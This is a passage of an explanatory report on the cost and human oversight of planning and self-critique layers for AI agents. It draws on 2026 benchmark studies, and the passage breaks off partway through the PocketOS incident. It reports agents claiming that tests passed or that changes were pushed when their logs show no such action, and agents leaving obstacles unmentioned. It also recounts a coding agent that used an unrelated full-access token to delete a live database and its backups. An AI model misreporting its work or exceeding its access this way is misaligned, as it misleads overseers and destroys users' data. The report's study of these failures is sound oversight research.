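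The airline could also test a version whose prompt contains the current seat count but no reflection. If the agent rebooks customers just as well with that fact, the airline can pay for a database query instead of a reflection.

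## Measuring the added cost against simpler agents

A reflection can improve the agent's next action and still cost more than it is worth. The airline could spend the same money on a stronger model, a second attempt or more staff, so a fair test compares the layered agent with those alternatives as well as with the plain agent.

### What the layer adds to the bill

In a survey of agent costs, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, approximate the cost of a run as

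cost ≈ αN + C_tools + C_memory + C_retries.

N is the number of tokens the model writes and α is the price per token. Each of the other terms is zero if the agent doesn't use the feature that term covers. A planner or critic raises N, and a rejected plan may add a retry. The formula leaves out the text the model reads, which grows quickly because the agent rereads its history at every step.

Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each of 20 steps. Over the run it reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens. A critic that reads the same history after every step doubles this to 420,000. If each critique also adds 200 tokens to the history, the total rises to 504,000. The critic has then added 294,000 tokens of reading, although its critiques total only 4,000 tokens.

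These proportions are realistic for customer service. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that their plain agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. With a reasoning model, which writes more, the ratio was about 17. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. In one of Yang and Shi's checks, ignoring this discount would have overstated the agent's cost by 42%.

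Yang and Shi compared the plain agent with a team of three agents running on one model. They used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which adds telecom tasks where the customer also operates a device. In the team, an orchestrator planned and handled the conversation, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy adviser answered questions about the rules. With a small Qwen model on a laptop, a telecom conversation took the plain agent about 2.3 minutes and the team about 12.

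### New ways to fail

A layer also brings faults that a plain agent has less often or not at all. A limit contains the damage from a fault in one run, and a log helps staff find which component caused it. Many of these faults are too rare to appear in a small pilot, so deliberate tests are necessary.

| Fault | Limit | Log | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program can't read the critic's reply | One retry, then treat the plan as unapproved | The raw reply and the reading error | Supply empty, cut-off and malformed replies |
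| The agent keeps revising | A cap on rounds, tokens and time for the whole task | Every version of the plan and the objection to it | Use a critic that rejects everything |
| The plan no longer matches the world | A fresh lookup before any step that the agent can't undo | The value and time of each lookup | Sell out the flight between planning and booking |
| The agent repeats an action after replanning | One booking per customer approval | The approval, the request and the result | Lose the reply after the booking succeeds, then force a new plan |

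How often the output is unreadable depends heavily on the model. In Yang and Shi's team, the program failed to read 1% to 7% of the plans from OpenAI and Google models, but 56% of those from the small Qwen model. After one failed retry, it sent the customer a message instead, which is safe but leaves the customer waiting with nothing done.

To keep the agents from working indefinitely, Yang and Shi gave them one shared token budget per conversation. Every call had to reserve tokens before it started. When the balance ran low, the program instructed the agents to finish, and when it was nearly gone, the program ended the conversation. They also capped each call, but a hosted Qwen model exceeded the cap and spent the whole budget on about 131,000 tokens of reasoning in a single call.

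Such a limit can itself cause failures. The budget was four times what the plain agent used in a fairly long conversation, but the team still ran out in 15% to 68% of conversations, depending on the model and domain, and most of those conversations failed. A layer's budget therefore has to reserve enough for the agent to finish the task, or at least to hand it over properly.

The orchestrator's plans also did not match the team's tools, because it could not see the tool descriptions. Of its 2,744 orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that did not exist. In a later test with only 18 orders, showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share carried out exactly as written to 72%.

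The most harmful fault for an airline is a repeated request. If a booking succeeds but the reply gets lost, the agent sees an error, writes a new plan and books the flight again, so the customer pays for two tickets. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) includes idempotency in its design for tool calls, which means that a request has the same effect whether the agent sends it once or several times. To achieve this, the agent's program attaches an identifier to the booking, and the booking system ignores a second request with the same identifier. The identifier should come from the customer's approval rather than the plan's step numbers, which may change in a new plan.

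### Cost per correct task and cost per extra correct task

The cost per correct task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, which spreads the cost of failed runs over the successful ones. Suppose a plain agent costs $0.50 per attempt and completes 60% of its tasks, while a layered agent costs $0.90 and completes 67%. The plain agent then costs $0.50/0.60 = $0.83 per correct task, and the layered agent costs $0.90/0.67 = $1.34.

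Over 100 tasks, the layered agent costs $40 more than the plain agent and completes seven more tasks, so each extra correct task costs $40/7 = $5.71. The airline should keep the plain agent if a member of staff can finish a failed booking for $4, but the layer saves money if that takes $15 of staff time. This assumes that someone notices which bookings failed and that the failures do no further harm.

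Retrying failed tasks may achieve the same improvement for less money. Running the plain agent again on its 40 failures would cost $20, half as much as the layer, and would match the layer's improvement if seven of the retries succeeded. Retrying requires a reliable way to detect failure and a task the agent can safely restart, so it would suit searching for flights better than cancelling one.

The cost per extra correct task is also very uncertain when the gain is small. If the measured gain is 7 points with 1,000 tasks for each agent, the true gain could plausibly be about 3 to 11 points, which puts the cost of each extra success between about $3.60 and $14. With 100 tasks each, the same measured gain could be due to chance.

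*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compares agents on both cost and accuracy, adds another useful baseline, a random split of tasks between two agents. By changing the split, a team can get any average cost and accuracy on the line between the two agents' results. Suppose a stronger model without a layer completes 75% of tasks at $1.10. Splitting tasks evenly between that model and the plain agent would complete 67.5% at an average of $0.80, which is both more accurate and cheaper than the layered agent.

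### Errors in published costs and scores

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued that benchmarks should report cost alongside accuracy, because focusing on accuracy alone leads to needlessly complex agents. The leaderboard, from the same research group, reported both the following year. In one comparison, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored within two percentage points of one that cost about a ninth as much.

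Some of the leaderboard's costs are wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated them from the published logs and found that the program had counted some model calls twice. The recorded usage was exactly double the true amount in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 on the airline tasks was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. The $180.49 figure for the same model, quoted at the start, comes from the same leaderboard and could also be too high. Doubling could account for all of a twofold cost difference, but only part of a ninefold one.

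Liu also found an error that had made one scaffold look much worse than another. On airline tasks that involve the database, the leaderboard's general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for the benchmark. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering the grader, so the leaderboard recorded those conversations as failures.

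The grader had scored only 51% of the general-purpose agent's conversations, compared with 98% of the other agent's. After Liu graded the rest, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the two agents disappeared. Most of the new passes came on tasks where the agent only had to leave the database unchanged, but its score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change.

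Planning and critique layers often change how a conversation ends, so the same thing could easily happen in a company's own tests. Before comparing two agents, a team should confirm that the grader scored every run, that it used the same version of the grader for both agents, and that the logged cost matches the provider's bill. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings and added warnings to the site, but by early November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs.

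### A controlled test of plans and final checks

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, September 2026) provides the most detailed cost comparison of separate components. The study also used τ²-bench, mostly its retail tasks, in which the agent handles orders, returns and exchanges.

To measure the value of a plan, the researchers wrote one by hand for each task and added it to the agent's prompt. As a control, they instead added the same number of shuffled words from the store's policy under the same heading. One plan listed eight steps, from identifying the customer to making the exchange, and its control was 95 shuffled words. Any difference between the two should come from the plan's content or readability, not from the length of the prompt.

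Across 265 matched pairs of runs, with four models and 23 tasks, the real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). Leaving out either of the two models that gained most makes the interval include zero. The plans helped mainly on the more complex tasks, where success rose by 13.0 points, compared with 2.1 points on the simpler ones. The shuffled text did not seem to harm the agents, since they scored 1.9 points higher with it than with no added text.

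The handwritten plans may have contained information that a real agent would not have, and the researchers did not record what the plans' writer knew. The published example ranks kinds of desk lamp by the customer's preference and prepares the agent for the customer to change their mind. A shop would normally learn these things during the conversation. The 7-point gain is therefore best read as the value of a very good plan, which an ordinary planner might not be able to write.

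The researchers also had each model write its own plan, which is much closer to what a planning layer does. Compared with no plan, this raised Qwen Turbo's success by 15.5 points. Doubao Pro gained 7.2 points, which could be chance, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi gained nothing. Token use rose for all four models, from 6% for Doubao Pro to 37% for Kimi.

In a separate retail experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared seven setups on 16 tasks, using six models. The repair loop in the table is a form of self-critique.

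| Setup | Correct | False passes | Cost per run | Cost per correct task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain agent | 37.9% | 58.3% | 1.4¢ | 3.6¢ |
| Handwritten plan | 48.1% | 50.2% | 1.4¢ | 2.8¢ |
| Shuffled text | 38.3% | 59.6% | 1.4¢ | 3.8¢ |
| Evaluation and repair loop | 36.2% | 57.0% | 2.7¢ | 7.4¢ |
| Controls on tool use | 41.9% | 56.8% | 1.5¢ | 3.5¢ |
| Final checker | 40.2% | 21.0% | 1.6¢ | 4.1¢ |
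| Plan, repair, memory, tool controls and checker | 35.9% | 18.3% | 7.4¢ | 20.6¢ |

The repair loop nearly doubled the cost of a run. It helped Claude Haiku, which went from no successes in 11 runs to 6 in 13, but none of the other five models improved. The full combination cost more than five times as much as the plain agent and completed no more tasks. Its figures are less reliable because it had only 142 runs, compared with 229 to 237 for the other setups, and a different mix of models.

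The final checker was a single extra call to the same model after the conversation ended. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. Even so, it rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%), though it also withheld 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). It added less than one cent to the cost of each task.

About 124 results got through this cheap checker, and 48 of them were wrong. The checker also helped the better agents least. It cut false passes by 70 points for Qwen Turbo, which rarely succeeded, but by only 10 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 6 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and those two smaller reductions could be chance. In a small pilot test on airline tasks, it again caught 61% of wrong results, but it also withheld 7 of 17 correct ones.

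The program rejected a result only if the checker's reply contained the word "INCOMPLETE", so it would have counted an empty or garbled reply as approval. An airline's program should require explicit approval instead.

### How the price of a false pass changes the choice

Zhang and colleagues combine the benefits and costs of a component in one formula. Its value per task, compared with the plain agent, is

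value = VΔP + LΔF − ΔC.

ΔP is the increase in the share of correct tasks, ΔF is the reduction in the share of false passes, and ΔC is the added cost of running the models. V is the value of a correct task and L is the loss from a false pass. The table shows the results for tasks that change a customer's records, averaged over V = $1, $5 and $20.

| Component | ΔP | ΔF | ΔC | Value if L is $2 | Value if L is $200 |
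|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten plan | 19.0 points | 16.8 points | $0.004 | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Final checker | 6.6 points | 48.4 points | $0.008 | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Full combination | −4.1 points | 49.8 points | $0.095 | $0.55 | $99.20 |

When a false pass costs $2, the plan is worth more than the checker because it produces more correct work. At $200, the checker is worth far more because almost all the value comes from avoiding false passes. The full combination is then worth slightly more than the checker alone, but it adds twelve times as much running cost and completes fewer tasks.

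The plan's gains are larger here than the earlier 7 points because this comparison uses different models and tasks, sets the plan against no added text, and gives every model equal weight. Claude Haiku counts for a sixth of the result despite having only about ten runs per setup. The checker runs after the work is finished, so its 6.6-point gain in correct work must be chance or a difference between the samples. Setting that gain to zero reduces the checker's value to $0.96 at the lower loss and $96.75 at the higher one.

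With that correction, the checker becomes more valuable than the plan when a false pass costs more than about 60% of what a correct task is worth, or about $3 for a $5 task. Wrongly cancelling a family's flights costs far more than that, so an airline would usually gain more from the checker. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, similarly suggests that high-value or high-risk tasks may justify stronger checking, while routine ones favour cheaper models and stricter stopping rules.

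The formula overstates the checker's value in two ways. First, it counts correct work at full value even if the checker withholds it. If the shop lost the whole value of those tasks, about 7% of the total, the checker's value at a $2 loss would fall from $0.96 to about $0.35. Handing them to staff might cost less. Second, the formula excludes the cost of staff time, writing plans and maintaining the system.

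The formula also assumes that rejecting a wrong result avoids the loss. But this checker ran after the agent had issued the refund or cancelled the order. A rejection alerts the shop to the error and may prevent further harm, though someone still has to undo the change. For the airline, a check just before the cancellation could prevent the loss.

### Planning and review at an equal budget

Extra model calls may help only because the model does more work. An equal-budget test controls for this by giving the simple and elaborate agents the same budget for model calls.

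*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which predates the three-agent tests, compared single agents with four kinds of team. Across 260 combinations of model, task set and design, the average effect of using a team was close to zero, but the effect varied widely. In financial research, where agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations separately, the average score rose from 0.349 with a single agent to 0.631 with a team led by an orchestrator. In a crafting game where each step depended on the last, the single agent scored 0.568 and the teams scored between 0.170 and 0.346.

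In one game task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although any agent could see both at once. Coordination increased the number of turns by 58% to 515%, depending on the design. Rebooking a flight resembles the crafting game more than the financial research, because the agent has to find seats before asking for approval and get approval before canceling.

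Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to help when a single agent solved fewer than about 45% of the tasks, and to hurt when it solved more. They suggest this as a practical threshold, but it is only a rough guide. Yang and Shi note that the statistical result behind it is no longer significant after correcting for related measurements, and that the study limited the number of rounds rather than enforcing a token budget in each run.

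Yang and Shi did enforce a budget in their own test, limiting the team to four times the plain agent's use. The team did worse than the plain agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. It also cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the plain agent, including the cost of the simulated customer.

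The team lost the most where the plain agent was strongest. In the two combinations where the plain agent solved more than 90% of the tasks, the team lost 71 and 81 points. In two others, the plain agent solved about a third of the tasks, so the threshold predicted a gain, but the team lost 13 and 22 points. Without the budget, which was removed in three combinations, the team matched the plain agent in two of them, but it used up to 5.5 times as many tokens.

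The team's extra checking did not clearly prevent harmful changes either. The team made wrongful changes to the records in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the plain agent, a difference that could be due to chance. It failed to make a necessary change in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the plain agent. These results are stronger evidence against this particular team, whose orchestrator could not see the tools, than against teams in general.

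The same study includes a test much closer to the planning and self-critique layer, in which a single agent made two calls at every turn. In the first call, it updated its plan, quoted the relevant policy and drafted its next action, this time with the tool descriptions in view. In the second, it reviewed the draft and then acted. Both cost measures in the table are calculated from the published counts and total costs for 150 conversations, and again include the simulated customer.

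| Tasks and model | Correct, plain | Correct, plan and review | Cost per correct task, plain | Cost per correct task, plan and review | Cost per extra correct task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51 | 54 | $0.11 | $0.26 | $2.84 |
| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 64 | 68 | $0.07 | $0.17 | $1.66 |
| Telecom, GPT-5-nano | 49 | 41 | $0.18 | $0.49 | No gain |

The layered agent wrote about five times as many tokens as the plain agent, and the differences in success could all be due to chance. A benefit of about 10 points is still possible in the first two rows. The layered agent also ran out of budget in 37 to 64 of the 150 conversations in each row, while the plain agent had no limit. With a larger budget, the layered agent might have had better results while using even more tokens.

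The number of corrections the review made overstated its usefulness. With Gemini, it changed the tool in 419 of 1,807 turns because the model kept drafting calls to tools that did not exist. A plain agent calls its tools directly and has little opportunity to make that mistake. A large number of corrections is therefore poor evidence that a critic is helping, since the planning step may have created the errors.

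Most of the other equal-budget studies that Yang and Shi review reach similar conclusions. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers often beat debate and reflection for the same number of tokens. In 2026, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams usually did worse than the most common of five answers, at up to ten times the cost. The strongest counterexample is a specialised verifier that checks an agent's actions against the policy and the conversation. It raised the chance of succeeding in all four tries at an airline task by 6 to 12 percentage points, but that study did not equalise the cost.

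Efficiency measures can also mislead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. But companies pay for total token use, so the bill can still be large when the average per agent is low.

### Elaborate scaffolds with newer models

Newer models already plan and check much of their work, so adding a planning or self-critique layer helps them less. The PDDL planning system described earlier helped GPT-5 mini but made almost no difference to the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. If the system costs the same with both models, it may be worth the money with GPT-5 mini but is not with Gemini 3 Flash.

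*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a public collection of test results, includes GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds on the same set of agent tasks:

| Scaffold | Accuracy | Average time | Average cost | Cost per correct task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 45.1% | 378 seconds | $0.70 | about $1.60 |
| OpenClaw | 45.1% | 502 seconds | $1.00 | about $2.20 |
| Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | 597 seconds | $2.30 | about $6.30 |

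The most expensive scaffold was also the slowest and least accurate. The three scaffolds differ in many ways, so the table doesn't show that planning or self-critique caused the difference. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found a similar pattern with seven scaffolds and five models on one software task, where higher cost did not reliably mean fewer failures. Codex cost a third as much as another scaffold in that study but failed a quarter of its runs, so even the cheaper choice needs testing on the task in question.

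None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, and Yang and Shi used only small, inexpensive ones, so the results don't rule out that a layer could help a current model. A team can find out by running the plain agent, the layered agent and a stronger plain model on the same few hundred tasks. Where retries are safe, it can also include a version that retries after a failed test. Repeating this at each model upgrade costs far less than running an unnecessary layer on every booking.

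### Reusing plans to reduce the cost

Many customer-service tasks follow the same pattern, so an agent doesn't have to plan each one from nothing. *Agentic Plan Caching* describes a system that saves plans from completed runs:

1. After a run, it extracts a general template from the plan.
2. When a new request arrives, it uses keywords to look for a matching template.
3. If it finds one, a small model fills in the details of the new task.
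4. If it doesn't, the agent writes a full plan as usual.

Across several applications, this reduced costs by 50.31% and delay by 27.28% on average while maintaining performance. The savings depend on how often requests match a template and how much of the original cost came from planning. Suppose planning accounts for $0.20 of the layered airline agent's $0.90, adapting a template costs $0.04, and 70% of requests match. The average planning cost falls to 0.7 × $0.04 + 0.3 × $0.20 = $0.088, which brings the whole task to about $0.79. If success stays at 67%, each extra correct task costs about $4.11 instead of $5.71.

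An even simpler version could use handwritten plans. Those used by Zhang and colleagues needed no planning call and added less than half a cent per task, so an airline could have staff write and test plans for its ten most common requests.

Reusing a cached plan can repeat a mistake. If a run succeeded only because of an exception for one customer, a template made from it could apply that exception to everyone. The airline should save plans only from bookings it has confirmed as correct, and discard them when the fare policy or the tools change. The template for a rebooking can keep the order of the steps and the instruction to check for seats before cancelling, but the agent has to check the seat count, the price and the customer's approval again each time.

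## Deciding what people still have to check

A cached template can put the steps of a rebooking in the right order, but the airline still has to decide how much of the agent's work its staff should check. Planning and self-critique layers might reduce the amount of checking, but how much they reduce it depends partly on what "less human oversight" means.

### Interruptions, review and authority

The phrase can refer to three changes:

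- Fewer interruptions: the agent works for longer without asking for approval, and people step in less often.
- Less review afterwards: staff check fewer finished bookings.
- Less authority: staff or customers no longer decide the outcome, such as whether someone gets an exception to the fare rules.

The airline could make any of these changes without the others. An agent might prepare a whole rebooking without asking any questions, then wait for a supervisor to approve it. That removes the interruptions but keeps the review and the supervisor's authority. Or staff might check only a tenth of the bookings, while the agent's permissions still prevent it from issuing refunds above $500.

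There is useful evidence on interruptions and review, but very little on authority, partly because accuracy doesn't determine who should decide. Even if a critic judged disputed refunds correctly 99% of the time, a customer might reasonably want a person to hear the appeal. In some cases the law determines who has authority. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system's output.

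### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

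Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that these users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who approve every action have less need to interrupt, so the rate would probably rise once they stopped doing so, even if they watched less closely. The data also don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments.

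The agent often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 stops. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them, needed a password or other access in 12%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may have asked unnecessary questions and may have failed to ask when it should have.

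Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions and better results can therefore occur together. But this does not show that planning or self-critique caused either change, since the models were improving and the staff were learning to use them.

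### How much review a checker saves

The final checker in Zhang, Xu and Chen's retail experiment gives a rough idea of how much review a critic could save. It rejected 61% of wrong results and 17% of correct ones. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, 700 of them correctly, and staff review only the results that the checker rejects:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Held for review | 119 | 183 | 302 |
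| Sent out | 581 | 117 | 698 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Staff review 302 results instead of 1,000, or 70% fewer. But 117 (17%) of the 698 results that go out without review are wrong. That is far better than sending out all 300 errors, and it may be acceptable for a shop that can easily correct an order, but an airline probably would not accept 117 wrong bookings.

The checker's error rates come from a small sample. It judged only 137 wrong results, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%, which would put the number of errors sent out between about 95 and 143. The example may also be too optimistic, because most of the agents in that experiment succeeded much less than 70% of the time and the checker helped the better agents least.

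A better agent changes the reviewers' work as well as the amount of it. If the agent gets 900 of the 1,000 tasks right and the checker's rates stay the same, staff review 214 results, and 39 errors go out. Of the results held for review, 153 (71%) are correct, compared with 39% before, so reviewers might start approving them without much thought.

Staff can't find the checker's false passes if they review only the results it rejects. The airline should also review a random sample of the accepted results. Checking 70 of the 698 would turn up about 12 errors, which would suggest a true error rate between about 10% and 28%. That range is wide, but the sample would quickly show if the checker had stopped working after a model upgrade. Including the sample, staff would review 372 results, 63% fewer than the full thousand.

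### What agents leave out of their reports

A reviewer often starts with the agent's own account of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such accounts with records of what the agents had done in 5,851 sessions. In these sessions, developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. For each session, the researchers looked for the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the user.

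On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, and even desirable, because a typical session had 59 actions and readers don't want a list of every file the agent opened. But the typical message contained only four claims, and about a third of all claims were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", rather than actions.

The researchers also gave each message, without the log, to a language model and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. They scored the lists with F1, a measure that combines how much of the log the model recovered with how many of its guesses were right. A perfect list scores 1, and the average was 0.20.

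A report that left out more of the agent's actions was only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove some of the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports left out about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

On average, agents skipped 27.7% of the steps they had planned. When an agent kept to its plan, its report matched the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The measure of resemblance is crude, since it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and a report with four claims has few to compare. It doesn't show that the reports were false, but a reviewer who finds that a report agrees with the plan has learned very little about what the agent did.

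Some claims had no support in the log. One agent wrote that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended before any such command. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found a supporting action for 36. They sampled only claims that had gone to a model for judgement and balanced the sample across its verdicts, so this isn't the general rate.

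The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the researchers judged unsupported, a false-pass rate of 59%. A team that uses a small model to check its agent's reports should test that model first, even when the model can read the log.

Agents can also fail to mention problems they run into. In November 2026, OpenAI found that in two tests its new models left obstacles unmentioned more often. An airline agent might fail to open the current fare policy, rely on what it remembers, and then tell the customer only that the booking is complete. That message gives a reviewer no reason to check further.

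The airline's program could build the review page from the log instead. Next to each claim in the agent's message, it could show the action that would prove it. For "seats confirmed", that would be the time and result of the last seat lookup, and for "customer approved", the customer's reply. If the program finds no such action, it should leave the space visibly empty. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest marking outcome claims that no action in the log verified.

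### Critiques as help for reviewers

An AI critic that makes too many mistakes to replace a human reviewer may still help one. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, while catching about as many real bugs.

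Those critics each judged a single summary or piece of code, whereas an agent's run may contain dozens of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three user studies of ways to check agents' work (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, participants found plain records of the agent's actions cumbersome, and an interface intended to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. That could be harmful, because people who feel sure tend to stop checking.

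*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes without help from a critic. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it passed the automatic checks but contained a "silent" defect, such as a mishandled special case. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

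Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence after missing a defect was nearly as high as after fixing one. They readily recognised the faulty code when the checks failed.

The failed checks worked much like a critic's warnings, except that they were always right. In the retail example, 119 of the checker's 302 objections were to correct work. The study therefore shows how much accurate, specific warnings can help, and a real critic would probably help less.

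Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. If the same is true of airlines, the best reviewers will be staff who know the fare rules well, whether or not they have used the agent before.

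Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so a long review is not necessarily careful. A very short review of a complicated booking is still a reasonable cause for concern.

### Saving reviewers' attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people get worse at oversight the more of it they do. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument has several steps:

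1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can follow them.
2. Most of the work looks fine, so people approve it by habit.
3. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they gradually lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake.
4. If developers use those approvals to train the next model, the training may reward reports that are easy to approve, which weakens review further.

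*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a related worry that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand.

Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots, rather than from staff who supervise agents for months. They describe the training loop in step 4 as a possibility but did not measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support part of the argument. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that people's caution fades quickly once the agent does something right, but the evidence is weak because the second result is based on only 11 tasks from six people.

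The same experiment offers some evidence that decline is not inevitable. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had scored. Practice may explain some of the gain, but companies can easily tell reviewers what they missed, and without that feedback reviewers have little chance to improve.

The usual reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people don't need to check everything. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. If the agent escalates only important or doubtful cases, reviewers can concentrate on those. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, but they doubt that better tools will be enough if reviewers are tired or no longer know the work.

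The retail example shows when selective review would catch more errors. Suppose staff catch a share h of the errors when they review all 1,000 results, and a share g of the errors in the 302 held results when they review only those. Full review catches 300h errors and selective review catches 183g, so selective review catches more if

183g > 300h, or h < 0.61g.

If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the held cases, selective review leaves fewer errors whenever they would catch less than about 55% while reviewing everything. The 39% in the coding experiment is below that, so selective review could leave fewer errors as well as take less time. But coding is a different kind of work, so an airline would have to measure both rates with its own staff, ideally on bookings where it already knows the right answer.

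Selective review can also make reviewers less reliable. Those who see only the strange cases may forget what a normal booking looks like, and those whose critic raises many false alarms may stop taking its warnings seriously. The random sample of accepted bookings helps with the first problem. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the cases. If a reviewer approves a booking with a planted error, the airline can offer them a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance. The airline must also make sure that planted errors never reach a real customer.

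They also suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. A staff member would read the fare rule and the customer's request, decide whether the ticket qualifies for a refund, and only then see what the agent proposed. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for the few cases where a wrong refusal or refund would be costly.

### Steering an agent with a written plan

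People can also use a plan to direct an agent before it acts. In the Crafter experiments, Paglieri and colleagues replaced the trained agent's own plans with ones written by a person. One plan was to move east, fight a skeleton and then collect iron ore. Another was to enter a cave and seal itself in with a stone block to survive the night, which no agent had done in training. With human-written plans, the agent collected diamonds and finished the game, which it never managed alone.

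This was a demonstration, and it involved more human work. It is useful because it shows a person controlling many actions by writing a sentence or two instead of approving each one. The agent that had learned to make its own plans through both stages of training also followed human plans more reliably than versions with less training.

The researchers note a conflict between efficiency and people's ability to steer the agent. Their planning penalty made the agent write fewer plans with little loss in its score, but people have nothing to edit when an agent writes no explicit plans. A company that trains its agent to save tokens may therefore also remove a convenient way to steer it.

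A supervisor at the airline could edit the rebooking plan to avoid overnight layovers or to offer a refund first. But approving a plan doesn't mean approving the actions that follow, because the agent may depart from it. The coding agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data skipped more than a quarter of their planned steps, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the supervisor approves a plan to rebook on the same airline, the program should record that limit and enforce it when the agent makes the booking.

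### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had a coding agent at work on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, interviewed Crane and quotes the account he posted online. The events were as follows:

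1. The agent found that its login credentials didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. To do so, it looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. The token gave full access to Railway's system, including the power to delete volumes.
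4. The agent sent the command. The volume held the live database, and its backups went too.

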